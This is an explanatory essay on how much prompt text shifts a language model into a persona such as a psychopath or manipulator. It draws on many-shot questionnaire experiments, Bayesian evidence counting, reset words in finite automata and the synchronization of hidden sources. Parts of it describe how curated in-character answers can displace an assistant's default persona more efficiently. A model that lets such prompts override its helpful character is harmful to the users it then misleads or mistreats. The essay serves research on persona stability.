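# How many prompt tokens it takes to lock a language model into a persona

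## What does it mean to lock a language model into a persona?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds one of them to the text, and repeats. It learns from documents written by all sorts of people, so it can continue a text in many different voices. A persona is one of these voices, with a consistent set of traits, views and habits that appear in the model's replies. The default persona of commercial chatbots is a polite and helpful assistant, but text in the prompt can displace it. The amount of text needed matters to anyone who wants to stop users from talking a chatbot out of its good behaviour, or to keep its character steady over a long conversation.

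Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) showed this effect with a personality questionnaire in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, "Is the following statement something you would say?" and then gave a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get one's way. With nothing else in the prompt, the model tends to answer as a well-behaved assistant would. The researchers then placed up to 128 questions before the new one, each with the answer a psychopath would give. The first few made little difference, but as more were added, the probability of a psychopath's answer to the new question rose steeply past one half and levelled off near 1. The curves had the same shape for other personas, such as a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The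 model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stayed the same throughout.

### Why a text predictor tracks the speaker

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the weights again, using dialogues, to favour helpful and harmless replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training refines one of the many characters the model learned in pretraining. The paper also notes a cruder method that works even on a model with no post-training. A developer can put sample dialogues before the user's request (one 2021 prompt had fourteen), which makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

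That cruder method relies on the context, which is all the text the model takes as input when it predicts the next token, including its own earlier replies. Each worked example in the context is called a shot, and the questionnaire experiment used up to 128 of them. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context, with no change to the model's weights.

Context can change which speaker a language model imitates, because knowing the speaker improves prediction. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on the books of one author, for eight authors including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. In all ten repetitions, every model predicted an unseen book by its own author better than the other authors' books. Picking the model with the smallest prediction error identified the author of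 a held-out text every time. A general-purpose model has to cover all eight authors with one set of weights, so it lowers its error if it can work out from the text so far which of them is writing. The author is then a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the text without appearing in it.

Large models now make this inference from very little text. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word snippets of her own writing, and it named her each time, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran the same kind of test on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time from a single review, without web search or a list of candidates.

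However, a model can name an author without writing as that author. Claude identifies Piper in Claude's usual voice. A chat has at least two speakers, and the persona depends on who writes the assistant's turns. An odd message from the user is mainly evidence about the user. In the questionnaire experiment, the psychopath's answers were in the assistant's own turns, so they were direct evidence about the assistant.

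### A small calculation

A reader can weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule. In this example, the reader considers only two personas, a helpful assistant and a manipulator. The prior is the probability of the manipulator before any evidence, here 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Each answer multiplies the odds by a ratio, the manipulator's probability of giving that answer divided by the assistant's. Using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, turns this multiplication into addition. Log-odds of zero mean that the two personas are equally probable, and negative values mean that the assistant is more probable. The ratios below are invented.

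| Evidence | Ratio | Added to log-odds | Total log-odds | Probability of manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | −4.60 | 1% |
| "Yes" to "I enjoy deceiving people" | 20 | +3.00 | −1.60 | 17% |
| "Yes" to "Rules are for other people" | 10 | +2.30 | +0.70 | 67% |
| "No" to "I apologise when I am wrong" | 5 | +1.61 | +2.31 | 91% |

The first piece of evidence is the strongest but moves the probability by only 16 points, while the weaker second piece moves it by 50. Steady progress in log-odds looks like a sudden switch in probability, as in the questionnaire curves. The sums assume that the answers are independent given the persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a similar formula to their data, adding accumulated evidence to the log prior odds. In their version, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of shots, so later shots add less than early ones. Their transition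 point, N*, is the number of shots at which the total reaches zero.

### Three things "locked" can mean

"Lock" can refer to a change in the model's belief, a change in its behaviour, or how well that change holds up against later evidence. "Belief" here means a probability that researchers infer from the model's outputs or internal state, and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

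Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured a model's belief from its hidden state, the numbers the network computes internally. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements from one persona, ended the list with "Another statement about myself:", and recorded the hidden state at that point. Lists of 128 statements gave them a reference direction for each of three personas: psychopathy, interest in science, and agreeableness. They then expressed the hidden state after a shorter list as a mixture of the three directions, with weights that sum to one, and took the weights as the model's belief. For lists of psychopathic statements, the weight on psychopathy rose as follows, with token counts estimated at about twelve per statement.

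| Statements | Tokens (approximate) | Weight on psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 190 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 770 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 1,540 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of one half, locking in the persona takes four statements, or about 50 tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it takes between 770 and 1,540 tokens on the same model and data. The early rows may be misleading. The method gives a starting value of one third because the three prompts are identical when the lists are empty. The default assistant is not among the three personas, so a weight of 0.50 shows that psychopathy is ahead of the science enthusiast and the agreeable person, but not whether it is ahead of the assistant. At four statements, the three directions account for only 5% of the variation in the hidden state, compared with 72% at 128 statements.

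Behaviour is easier to measure and is what users see. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues equates the probability of an in-character answer with the probability of the persona, so belief and behaviour reach one half together by assumption. Yan and colleagues could check this because they repeated their measurement in the question-and-answer format, this time with five personas. The internal weight had a correlation of 0.92 with the log-odds of the in-character answer, but two correlated measures can still cross a threshold at different points. The weight levelled off at around 0.7 in this format, whereas the probability of an in-character answer came close to 1 in the original questionnaire experiment on the same model. The answers would therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 in fewer than 128 shots, while the internal weight would not reach it.

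The link between belief and action also appears to depend on the question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease or which player in a party game is secretly the werewolf. They fitted a single number to each case, representing the model's degree of belief, and tested how well it predicted the answers. In the strongest models it predicted them well, and decisions flipped close to a fixed level of belief. Weaker models were noisier, and their flipping point changed with the wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the question described the action as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The study didn't test beliefs about personas, so applying its results to them is a guess. If the results do carry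 over, a small model could, for example, cross the behavioural threshold after 10 shots on one test question and 30 on another, even if its belief at any given number of shots were the same for both questions.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes a persona that the conversation still represents from one that the model still acts out. A transcript full of a character's lines is therefore weak evidence that the model's next reply will be in character.

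In the third meaning, which is probably the closest to the everyday sense of a lock, the persona persists despite later evidence against it. In the small calculation, the manipulator has a probability of 91% after three answers. If the assistant is twenty times more likely than the manipulator to give the next answer, that answer subtracts 3.00 from the log-odds and the manipulator's probability falls to 34%. If a fourth manipulative answer, as weak as the third, had come first, the log-odds would have reached 3.92 before the contrary answer, and the manipulator would have remained more likely, at 72%. The number of answers needed therefore depends on what "locked" means: two for a belief above one half, three for a change in behaviour if the model acts in character only above 90%, and four for a persona that survives one strong contrary answer. At roughly 22 tokens an answer, those are 44,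 66 and 88 tokens.

No finite number of tokens can lock in a persona against unlimited contrary evidence, unless the old persona could never have produced the text. Simpler machines do allow a limited guarantee, since a reset word is an input that brings a finite automaton to the same state wherever it started. A claim that a persona is locked in this third sense has to specify what the persona withstood. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* describes a stable persona as one where the model keeps the same propensities even in unfamiliar contexts, which is a demanding standard but hard to quantify. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long programming sessions, addresses the narrower question of whether a single exchange can restore the assistant's manner after it has drifted. *Layered Mutability* (2026) hypothesizes that when someone edits an agent's self-description and then restores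 it, 50 memories from the intervening period carry the changed behaviour forward. Another possible explanation it gives is that any change to the context, including the restoration, shifts the replies.

A result from Yan and colleagues hints that personas don't lock very firmly, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model. They mixed psychopathic and science-loving statements in lists of 32, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements. A reader who was sure that one of the two personas had written the whole list would be nearly certain which one if 24 statements fit one persona and 8 fit the other. The near-linear relationship looks more like averaging, in which contrary statements can always pull the result back. Alternatively, the model's repertoire may include personas that are both psychopathic and science-loving.

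### Shots, tokens and what a count depends on

Experimenters usually count shots rather than tokens, but shots vary in length. Yan and colleagues used two formats for the same kind of persona data. A bare statement such as "I have what it takes to get to the top" is about 12 tokens with its dash and line break. The question-and-answer version repeats a fixed question each time and is about 22 tokens, or a little over 30 with the markers that separate the turns of a chat. On these estimates, 128 shots is about 1,500 tokens in the first format and about 4,000 in the second with the chat markers included. In the 2021 assistant prompt, one shot was an entire conversation. Piper's snippets contained no shots, but their length can still be compared with the others in tokens. They come to 200 tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words.

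Tokens are the better unit for comparison, though they do not all carry the same evidence. Most of a question-and-answer shot is the question, and only the last word comes from the persona. The amount of evidence in that word also varies, and Yan and colleagues offer a rough argument for why. If five personas are equally likely, a "Yes" to a statement that only one of them would endorse identifies that persona, which gives log 5, or 1.61, units of evidence on the natural-log scale. A "No" to a statement typical of another persona rules out only that one, which gives log 5/4, or 0.22. By this reckoning, a "Yes" gives about seven times as much evidence as a "No" of the same length.

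How much evidence it takes to change a model's persona depends on the persona it starts with. In the small calculation, lowering the manipulator's prior from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would move the crossing point from the second answer to the fifth, assuming further answers were as weak as the third. Post-training plausibly has a similar effect by raising the prior on the assistant. It is an open question whether that is all it does, and *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists this question among its projects.

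The target matters as well. Bigelow and colleagues found that narcissism needed more shots than their other personas, and suggest that its answers carry a weaker signal. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama needed only a few shots, while a task without a persona, learning swapped labels for the mood of financial news, took many more. Similar voices are also harder to tell apart. Stropkay and colleagues found that a model of L. Frank Baum, who created the Oz books, predicted the writing of Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued them, almost as well as her own model did. A model may be unable to adopt a target it barely knows. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors.

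Some kinds of text identify the speaker faster than others. Stropkay and colleagues retrained their author models on stripped-down versions of the books. With only the content words left, the models reliably distinguished their own author from the others for six of the eight authors. With only function words such as "the" and "of", they did so for five, and with only the sequence of parts of speech, for three.

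## What is the shortest input that forces a machine into a known state?

A prompt that could bring a model to the same persona regardless of the earlier conversation would be a very strong kind of lock. Automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, has an exact version of this idea, and mathematicians have worked since the 1960s on how long such an input has to be.

The machine is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and reads letters from a finite alphabet. Its current state and the letter it reads determine its next state. A word is any sequence of letters, and a reset word, or synchronizing word, leads to the same final state from every starting state. Someone who doesn't know the machine's state can therefore enter a reset word and know the resulting state without observing it. If Q is the set of all states and δ(Q, w) is the set of states the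 machine could be in after the word w, then w is a reset word when δ(Q, w) has exactly one member.

### Černý's four-state machine

The standard example comes from the mathematician Ján Černý. Its four-state version has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. The letter a moves the machine to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. The letter b moves it from 3 to 0 and leaves the other states unchanged. The nine-letter word b aaa b aaa b resets this machine. The table tracks all four starting states at once.

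| Letters entered so far | States the machine could be in |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| b aaa | 0, 1, 3 |
| b aaa b | 0, 1 |
| b aaa b aaa | 0, 3 |
| b aaa b aaa b | 0 |

Only b can merge two states, and only when they are 0 and 3. The a's move two of the remaining possible states into those positions. Volkov's *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025) reports that Černý proved no shorter word works. It uses the same machine with the letters swapped.

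Merging states as early as possible gives a longer word. After the first b, two a's make the possible states 0, 2 and 3, so a second b leaves two possibilities after four letters instead of five. But those two are 0 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the cycle, and merging them takes six more letters (abaaab), so the greedy word has ten letters.

### When a reset word exists

Some machines have no reset word. A machine has one exactly when, for every pair of states, some word takes both to the same state. A reset word does this for every pair. Conversely, suppose every pair can be merged, and start with all n states possible. Entering a word that merges two of the possible states reduces their number by at least one. Repeating this at most n − 1 times leaves a single state, and the words joined in order form a reset word.

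The test works backwards from pairs of states that merge. In Černý's machine, the letter b merges 0 and 3 in one step. The letter a sends 2 and 3 to 3 and 0, so merging 2 and 3 takes two letters. Working back further, 1 and 2 take three letters, 0 and 1 take four, 1 and 3 take five, and 0 and 2 take six. All six pairs can merge, so a reset word must exist.

For a fixed alphabet, the time needed to check whether a machine with n states has a reset word grows with n² (Szykuła, 2026, *Synchronizing Automata*, a survey of open problems). A machine with 100 states has 4,950 pairs of states but 2^100 possible sets of states. Finding the shortest reset word is much harder than checking whether one exists. Fernau and Rystsov (2026), in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata*, note that deciding whether a machine has a reset word of at most a given length is NP-complete, which means that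 no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

A permutation automaton always fails the test. Each letter only rearranges the states, so no word can take two different states to the same one. Černý's machine would be a permutation automaton if it had only the letter a. Another example is a two-state machine that switches state at every letter and so tracks whether the number of letters has been even or odd. Its final state depends on its starting state, however long the input.

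### How long the shortest reset word can be

Černý's example belongs to a family with one machine for each number of states n, and the shortest reset word for the n-state machine has (n − 1)² letters. The Černý conjecture is that every n-state machine with a reset word has one with at most (n − 1)² letters.

Mathematicians have proved only far weaker bounds. The classic one comes from the greedy method. Szykuła shows that if k states are still possible, reducing their number takes at most (n − k + 2)(n − k + 1)/2 letters. For n = 4, the limit is one letter when four states are possible, three letters when three are, and six when two are. The greedy route through Černý's machine reaches each of these limits, using b, then aab, then abaaab. Adding up the limits for any n gives (n³ − n)/6, the Pin–Frankl bound.

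Apart from a slight refinement, that bound was the best known for 33 years. Szykuła then lowered the coefficient of n³ from 0.1667 to 0.1664, and Yaroslav Shitov lowered it to about 0.1654, the current record. For 100 states, the conjectured maximum is 9,801 letters, while the leading term of Shitov's bound is about 165,000. No one has proved a general bound that grows only with the square of n.

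Typical machines are much easier to reset. Suppose a machine has n states and two letters, and the next state for each pair of state and letter is chosen at random. Chapuy and Perarnau proved that the shortest reset word then has length at most a constant times √n log n, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. Szykuła's experiments with up to 10,000 states suggest that the length actually grows as √n. The second letter is essential, because a random machine with one letter has a reset word with probability only 1/n.

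In July 2026, *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (Zhu, 2026) proved the conjecture for a large new class of machines, those with a letter that, if entered repeatedly, leads every state into the same cycle. Zhu obtained the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and then checked it. Earlier results covered the cases where the cycle contains all the states, as in Černý's machines, or a prime number of them. For the whole class, the best earlier bound was roughly twice the conjectured length.

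Zhu's proof builds the reset word from its end. It starts with one target state on the cycle and adds letters at the front of the word so that more and more of the cycle leads to the target. If the cycle has m states and every state reaches it within ℓ repetitions of the special letter, the word has at most (m − 1)(n − 1) + mℓ letters, which is never more than (n − 1)². For the paper's five-state example, with m = 3 and ℓ = 2, the formula gives a limit of 14 letters, while the conjectured limit is 16.

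The general conjecture still appears to be open in early December 2026. Fernau and Rystsov treated it as unproved in November, as did Păun in *G+ Method and Černý Conjecture* (2026). It is also absent from *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model that includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and several theorems about automata. At least one claimed proof has failed. Avraham Trahtman posted several versions of it over the years, then told Volkov in February 2024 that he had found an error.

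### Choosing the input and reading the output

Finding a reset word is a control problem. The controller knows the machine's rules, chooses the input letters, and doesn't need to see the output. A reader of text has an observation problem, inferring a machine's state from what it emits. Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, describe the two problems as dual, because a designer's inputs can play the role of an observer's measurements. Their example of control is a digital computer, which has to reach a stable and repeatable state when it is switched on.

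Černý's machine shows both the duality and its limits. Suppose a coin flip picks each letter, and an observer who knows the rules sees the letters but not the state. The observer can keep the same list of possible states as in the table above, and will know the state once only one is left. But the observer has to wait for useful letters to turn up, which takes 50 letters on average, compared with nine for someone who can choose them.

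Observation can also succeed where control is impossible. A machine that only steps round a cycle of four states is a permutation automaton, so it has no reset word. But if it prints X in state 0 and Y in the other three, a reader who sees a single X knows the state from then on. The X rules out the other three possibilities without merging any states. Fernau and Rystsov also study homing sequences, which combine control and observation. An experimenter chooses the inputs and works out the final state from the machine's outputs.

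In these examples, the observer ends up certain of the machine's state. Ordinary text seldom rules out a hypothesis completely, so a reader can only assign a probability to each hidden state, which is called a belief state.

A prompt's writer chooses its tokens, as a controller does, and the model uses them as evidence about the speaker, as an observer would. In the questionnaire experiment of Bigelow and colleagues, the researchers chose which answers went into the prompt, but those answers changed the model's behaviour only through what they indicated about the character giving them. Choosing the answers should reduce the number of tokens needed, since some answers carry far more evidence than others. A prompt writer can pick just the most informative answers, which would appear only now and then in natural text from the same character. Searches for effective short prompts take this selection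 much further.

The letter b has the same effect on an automaton whatever the motives of the person who enters it, but a prompt's effect on a language model may depend on motive. Evidence selected to persuade is worth less than the same evidence found by chance, and a careful reader discounts it. A model that recognised a prompt as a deliberate attempt to change its persona might likewise shift less than the number of telling answers would suggest.

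### A reset word for a language model

For a language model, a reset word would be a passage after which the earlier context no longer matters. If two conversations with different histories both ended with this passage, the model would make identical predictions for both from then on, whatever text was added next to both.

Every model with a finite context window has such passages. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each position in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, sees at most the L preceding tokens, where L is the length of the window. Any L tokens therefore push out everything before them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the questionnaire experiment, L is about 128,000. The persona prompts in that experiment were roughly 4,000 tokens at most.

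A much shorter passage is unlikely to be a reset word in this strict sense. If the earlier context contains a door code and the model can still give it after reading the passage, the passage has not reset the model, and developers train models to retrieve such details. An earlier instruction could also ask the model to treat the passage as a quotation. A persona lock needs less than a strict reset, because the passage only has to stop earlier text from influencing the character of the replies, even if the model can still recall facts from that text.

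No published work appears to apply the length bounds for reset words to language models. The closest is probably *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), which tested whether small transformers could check that brackets balance in sequences where a special symbol cancels everything before it. The paper proves that a one-layer network of the kind it studied cannot do this, because the network gives the reset symbol the same weight wherever it appears. A two-layer network performed well, so transformers can learn to use a reset symbol when the training data contain one. Ordinary prose has no word that reliably cancels the text before it, although the marker that some developers place between unrelated training documents may come close.

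The bounds would be useless for this purpose anyway, because n, the number of states, is far too large. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) both describe a language model as a finite-state machine in which each state is one possible content of the window. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, n is about T^K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary and a window of roughly 128,000 tokens each, so n has more than 650,000 digits. The conjectured bound of (n − 1)² has about twice as many digits, and even √n has more than 320,000. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* argues that most of these windows are not valid language and that the realistic count depends on how many tokens can sensibly follow each window. If only two could, n would still have more than 38,000 digits.

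All these figures are far larger than the 128,000 tokens that certainly suffice. The bounds in n have to cover the worst-case machine, whereas a context window is a simple queue in which each new token displaces the oldest. A queue with K places resets in K steps, however many different contents it could have. Counting states by the network's internal activations doesn't work either, because activations are continuous and the theory applies only to machines with a finite number of states.

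Personas are not states in the required sense, so counting them does not give a valid ceiling. Five personas would give (5 − 1)² = 16 letters, if a letter is one answer to a questionnaire, but an automaton's next state must depend only on its current state and the next letter. In the earlier calculation, the manipulator was leading after both three and four manipulative answers, yet the same contrary answer put the assistant back in front after three and not after four. A usable state would have to include the strength of the belief, which varies continuously.

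For a reader that follows Bayes' rule, this continuous state behaves like a permutation automaton. Suppose two readers give the manipulator prior probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, or log-odds of −4.60 and −9.21. Each answer adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the gap stays at 4.61 and no sequence of answers is a reset word. The readers' probabilities can still become almost equal. Păun measures the similarity of two probability distributions with the Dobrushin coefficient, which adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. It ranges from 0 for distributions with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The table applies it to the two readers.

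| Total evidence for the manipulator (log-odds) | Probability, prior of 1 in 100 | Probability, prior of 1 in 10,000 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 7 | 92% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 99.997% | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| 7, after contrary answers worth 8 | 92% | 10% | 0.18 |

With total evidence of 15, the readers are nearly indistinguishable, and someone testing their behaviour at that point could conclude that the prompt had reset them. The contrary answers then make them diverge again. This cannot happen in an automaton, because two states that have merged stay merged whatever letters follow.

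## How fast can an ideal reader identify the hidden source of a text?

A model that treats its prompt as evidence has no reset word, but it can still become more confident about who is speaking. It can do so faster when the possible sources write more differently. The natural benchmark is an ideal reader, which knows exactly how each source behaves and how common each one is, and applies Bayes' rule without error. No language model can have a lower average prediction error than this reader on the same texts, so the reader's speed indicates how much text a change of persona should take.

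### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves between states and emits a token at each step. The reader sees the tokens but not the states. Each state has a fixed probability for every combination of token and next state. Unlike the automata of the previous section, the model takes no input.

The reader updates its belief state, the probabilities it gives to the hidden states, in three steps for each new token. First, it multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that a source in that state would emit the token. Then it moves each product to the state that the source would enter next. Finally, it divides all the products by their sum so they add up to one. Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a source in state s emits x and moves to s′. The new belief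 state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. That sum is also the probability that the reader gave to x before seeing it. The earlier calculation with the manipulator and the assistant was the simplest case, with two states and no movement between them.

The Even process, a standard example, shows how the reader updates when the source moves between hidden states. It emits 0s and 1s, and every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. In state A, it emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in A, so the reader starts with probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

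Suppose the first token is a 1. The source was in A with probability 2/3, and from A it emits a 1 with probability 1/2 and moves to B, so B gets 1/3. It was in B with probability 1/3, and from B it always emits a 1 and moves to A, so A also gets 1/3. Dividing by the sum gives each state a probability of 1/2. A second 1 returns the belief to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and further 1s make it alternate between these two beliefs. But only A can emit a 0, and the source stays in A when it does, so a single 0 makes the reader certain that the source is in A.

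### Certainty after finitely many tokens

A reader synchronizes to a source by becoming certain of its hidden state. In *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, Travers and Crutchfield (2010) call a source exactly synchronizable if, with probability 1, the reader becomes certain after finitely many tokens. They study sources with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, in which the current state and the emitted token determine the next state. Because of this last condition, a reader who becomes certain of the state stays certain.

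The Even process meets this definition, and so does the Golden Mean process, which never emits two 1s in a row. After a 0, the Golden Mean process emits either token with equal probability, and after a 1 it must emit a 0. The last token reveals the state, so the reader knows the state after one token. Crutchfield and Feldman (2003), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, analysed both processes, using a Golden Mean process with the two symbols swapped. They found that the processes are equally random, because a reader who knows the state has an average uncertainty of 0.462 nats about the next token in both. The uncertainty before the first token is also 0.637 nats for both. The table follows from the update rule.

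| Tokens read | Uncertainty about next token, Golden Mean (nats) | Uncertainty about next token, Even (nats) | Chance that the reader is still unsure of the state, Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.606 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.549 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.462 | 0.506 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.1% |

The reader of the Even process needs 3.3 tokens on average, but Crutchfield and colleagues point out that no fixed number is always enough, because the text so far may consist entirely of 1s.

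For the Even process, the chance that the reader is still unsure halves with every two tokens. Travers and Crutchfield proved that this chance falls exponentially for any exactly synchronizable source. After L tokens it is at most Kα^L, where K and α are constants and α is below 1. For the Even process, α is about 0.71. The proof uses the fact that an exactly synchronizable source has at least one finite word that makes the reader certain. From any state, the source has some minimum probability p of emitting that word within the next n tokens, so the chance of missing it in m blocks of n tokens is at most (1 − p)^m.

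They also give a test that works on pairs of states, like the test for reset words. For every pair, there must be a text that only one of the two states can produce, or one that both can produce and that leads both to the same state. The Even process passes, since only state A can produce a 0. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) treats each possible starting state as the start of a path. A path ends if the source could not have emitted the next token from its current state, and paths merge if they reach the same state. The reader is certain of the state when one path is left. In the paper's example, a longer-memory relative of the Golden Mean process, three tokens are always enough, and two are enough if they are 0 and then 1.

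The reader's speed depends on more than the number of states and the randomness of the source. Crutchfield and Feldman compared sources that repeat a block of five symbols forever, which have five states and no randomness. Finding the position in the block takes 2.4 tokens on average if the block is 11000, but 3.2 if it is 10101, because different positions look alike for longer. They also analysed a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source is exactly as random as the Golden Mean and Even processes, but the gap between the reader's uncertainty and its final level shrinks by about 19% per token, compared with 29% for the Even process.

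### Certainty only in the limit

For some sources, the reader can never be certain of the hidden state. The Alternating Biased Coins process alternates between two coins with different biases, and the reader doesn't know which coin went first. Either coin can land heads or tails, so no sequence of tosses rules out either starting coin. Every toss also swaps the states, so the two possible paths are never in the same state at the same time. This is the two-state machine from the previous section that switches at every letter and has no reset word.

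The reader can still get arbitrarily close to certainty, given enough text. Suppose the true path makes each token c times as probable, on average, as the false path does, with c above 1. After L tokens, the true path's probability is roughly c^L times the false path's. This is asymptotic synchronization, in which the reader's doubt shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, Travers and Crutchfield (2010) measured this doubt as the total probability that the reader gives to every state except the likeliest. They proved that, for some constants K and α, with α again below 1, the chance that the doubt exceeds α^L after L tokens is at most Kα^L. The reader is therefore almost certain after a long text, except in the very rare cases where the text is misleading. The result holds for every source that meets their conditions and is not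 exactly synchronizable, as long as no two of its states give the same probabilities for all future text.

These guarantees fail if the token does not determine the next state. One example is a source with two states, C and D. In C, it always emits a 1 and then either stays or moves to D. In D, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to C. After every 0, the reader is certain that the source is in C. The reader loses that certainty one token later, because the next token is always a 1, after which the source could be in either state.

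Ordinary prose resembles the alternating coins more than the Even process, since it seldom rules out an author completely.

### Sources that never change

A nonergodic source is a mixture of sources, one of which is picked at the start of each text and used throughout. In *Signatures of Infinity*, Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) build one by randomly drawing a new coin bias for each sequence of tosses. Tosses of a given coin are independent, so past tosses help predict future ones only for someone who doesn't know the bias and can use them to estimate it. The source is nonergodic because the proportion of heads in a sequence, however long, reflects that sequence's coin rather than the average across all sequences.

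A library is roughly a source of this kind, since most books have the same author from beginning to end. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes written text as a hierarchy of such hidden choices, including language, genre, author and attitude. A fixed persona fits the same description, although a real conversation can switch personas partway through.

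No token moves the text from one component (the source picked for the text) to another, so no input can reset the component. Travers and Crutchfield's theorems don't cover this case directly, because they require every state to be reachable from every other. A reader can still learn which component is active by adding up log-odds, as it did for the two starting coins.

### Estimating the number of tokens

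Suppose that the text comes from source P and that the only rival is source Q. Each token x adds log[P(x)/Q(x)] to the log-odds in favour of P. Some tokens add a negative amount, but the average over text from P is

D = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This is the information per token, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is positive unless the two sources give every token the same probability. The log-odds start at minus the log of the prior odds against P and rise by D per token on average. They have to reach the log of the target odds, so the number of tokens needed is

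n ≈ [log(prior odds against P) + log(target odds)] / D.

Suppose a reader must tell whether a series of tosses comes from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. If the 60% coin is the true source, each head adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 nats, of evidence for it, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The average gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081 nats per toss. A reader who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true coin needs ln 1,000 + ln 99 = 6.91 + 4.60 = 11.50 nats to reach a probability of 99% (odds of 99 to 1), which takes about 142 tosses. If the coins instead land heads 90% and 10% of the time, the average gain is 1.758 nats per toss, and about 7 tosses are enough.

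The estimate is slightly too low, because the log-odds move in steps and usually overshoot the target. With the 60% and 40% coins, the reader needs 29 more heads than tails, which takes 145 tosses on average. The number of tosses varies widely between sequences, with a standard deviation of about 59. The next table applies the formula to other coins and priors, always with a target of 99%.

| Chance of heads, true coin and rival | Information per toss (nats) | Tosses, even prior odds | Tosses, 1,000 to 1 against | Tosses, 1,000,000 to 1 against |
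|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.758 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.081 | 57 | 142 | 227 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.020 | 229 | 573 | 917 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.0008 | 5,700 | 14,400 | 23,000 |

The row for the 60% and 40% coins also applies when the reader sees the two coins tossed alternately and has to work out which went first. Making the true source a thousand times less likely at the outset adds only 85 tosses for these coins. Similarity between the sources matters far more, because halving the difference between the two percentages roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed.

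Small differences can still add up quickly in ordinary text. Claude named Kelsey Piper from snippets of about 200 tokens. An ideal reader would need 18.4 nats of evidence to go from odds of a million to one against her to 99% confidence that she was the author. That averages 0.092 nats per token, slightly more than one toss of the 60% coin provides.

The tokens of real text are not independent, but the formula still works if P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the token given everything before it. The information per token then varies along the text, and D is its average. Repeating a sentence many times adds little information, because after several copies both sources would give another copy high probability, so it hardly favours either.

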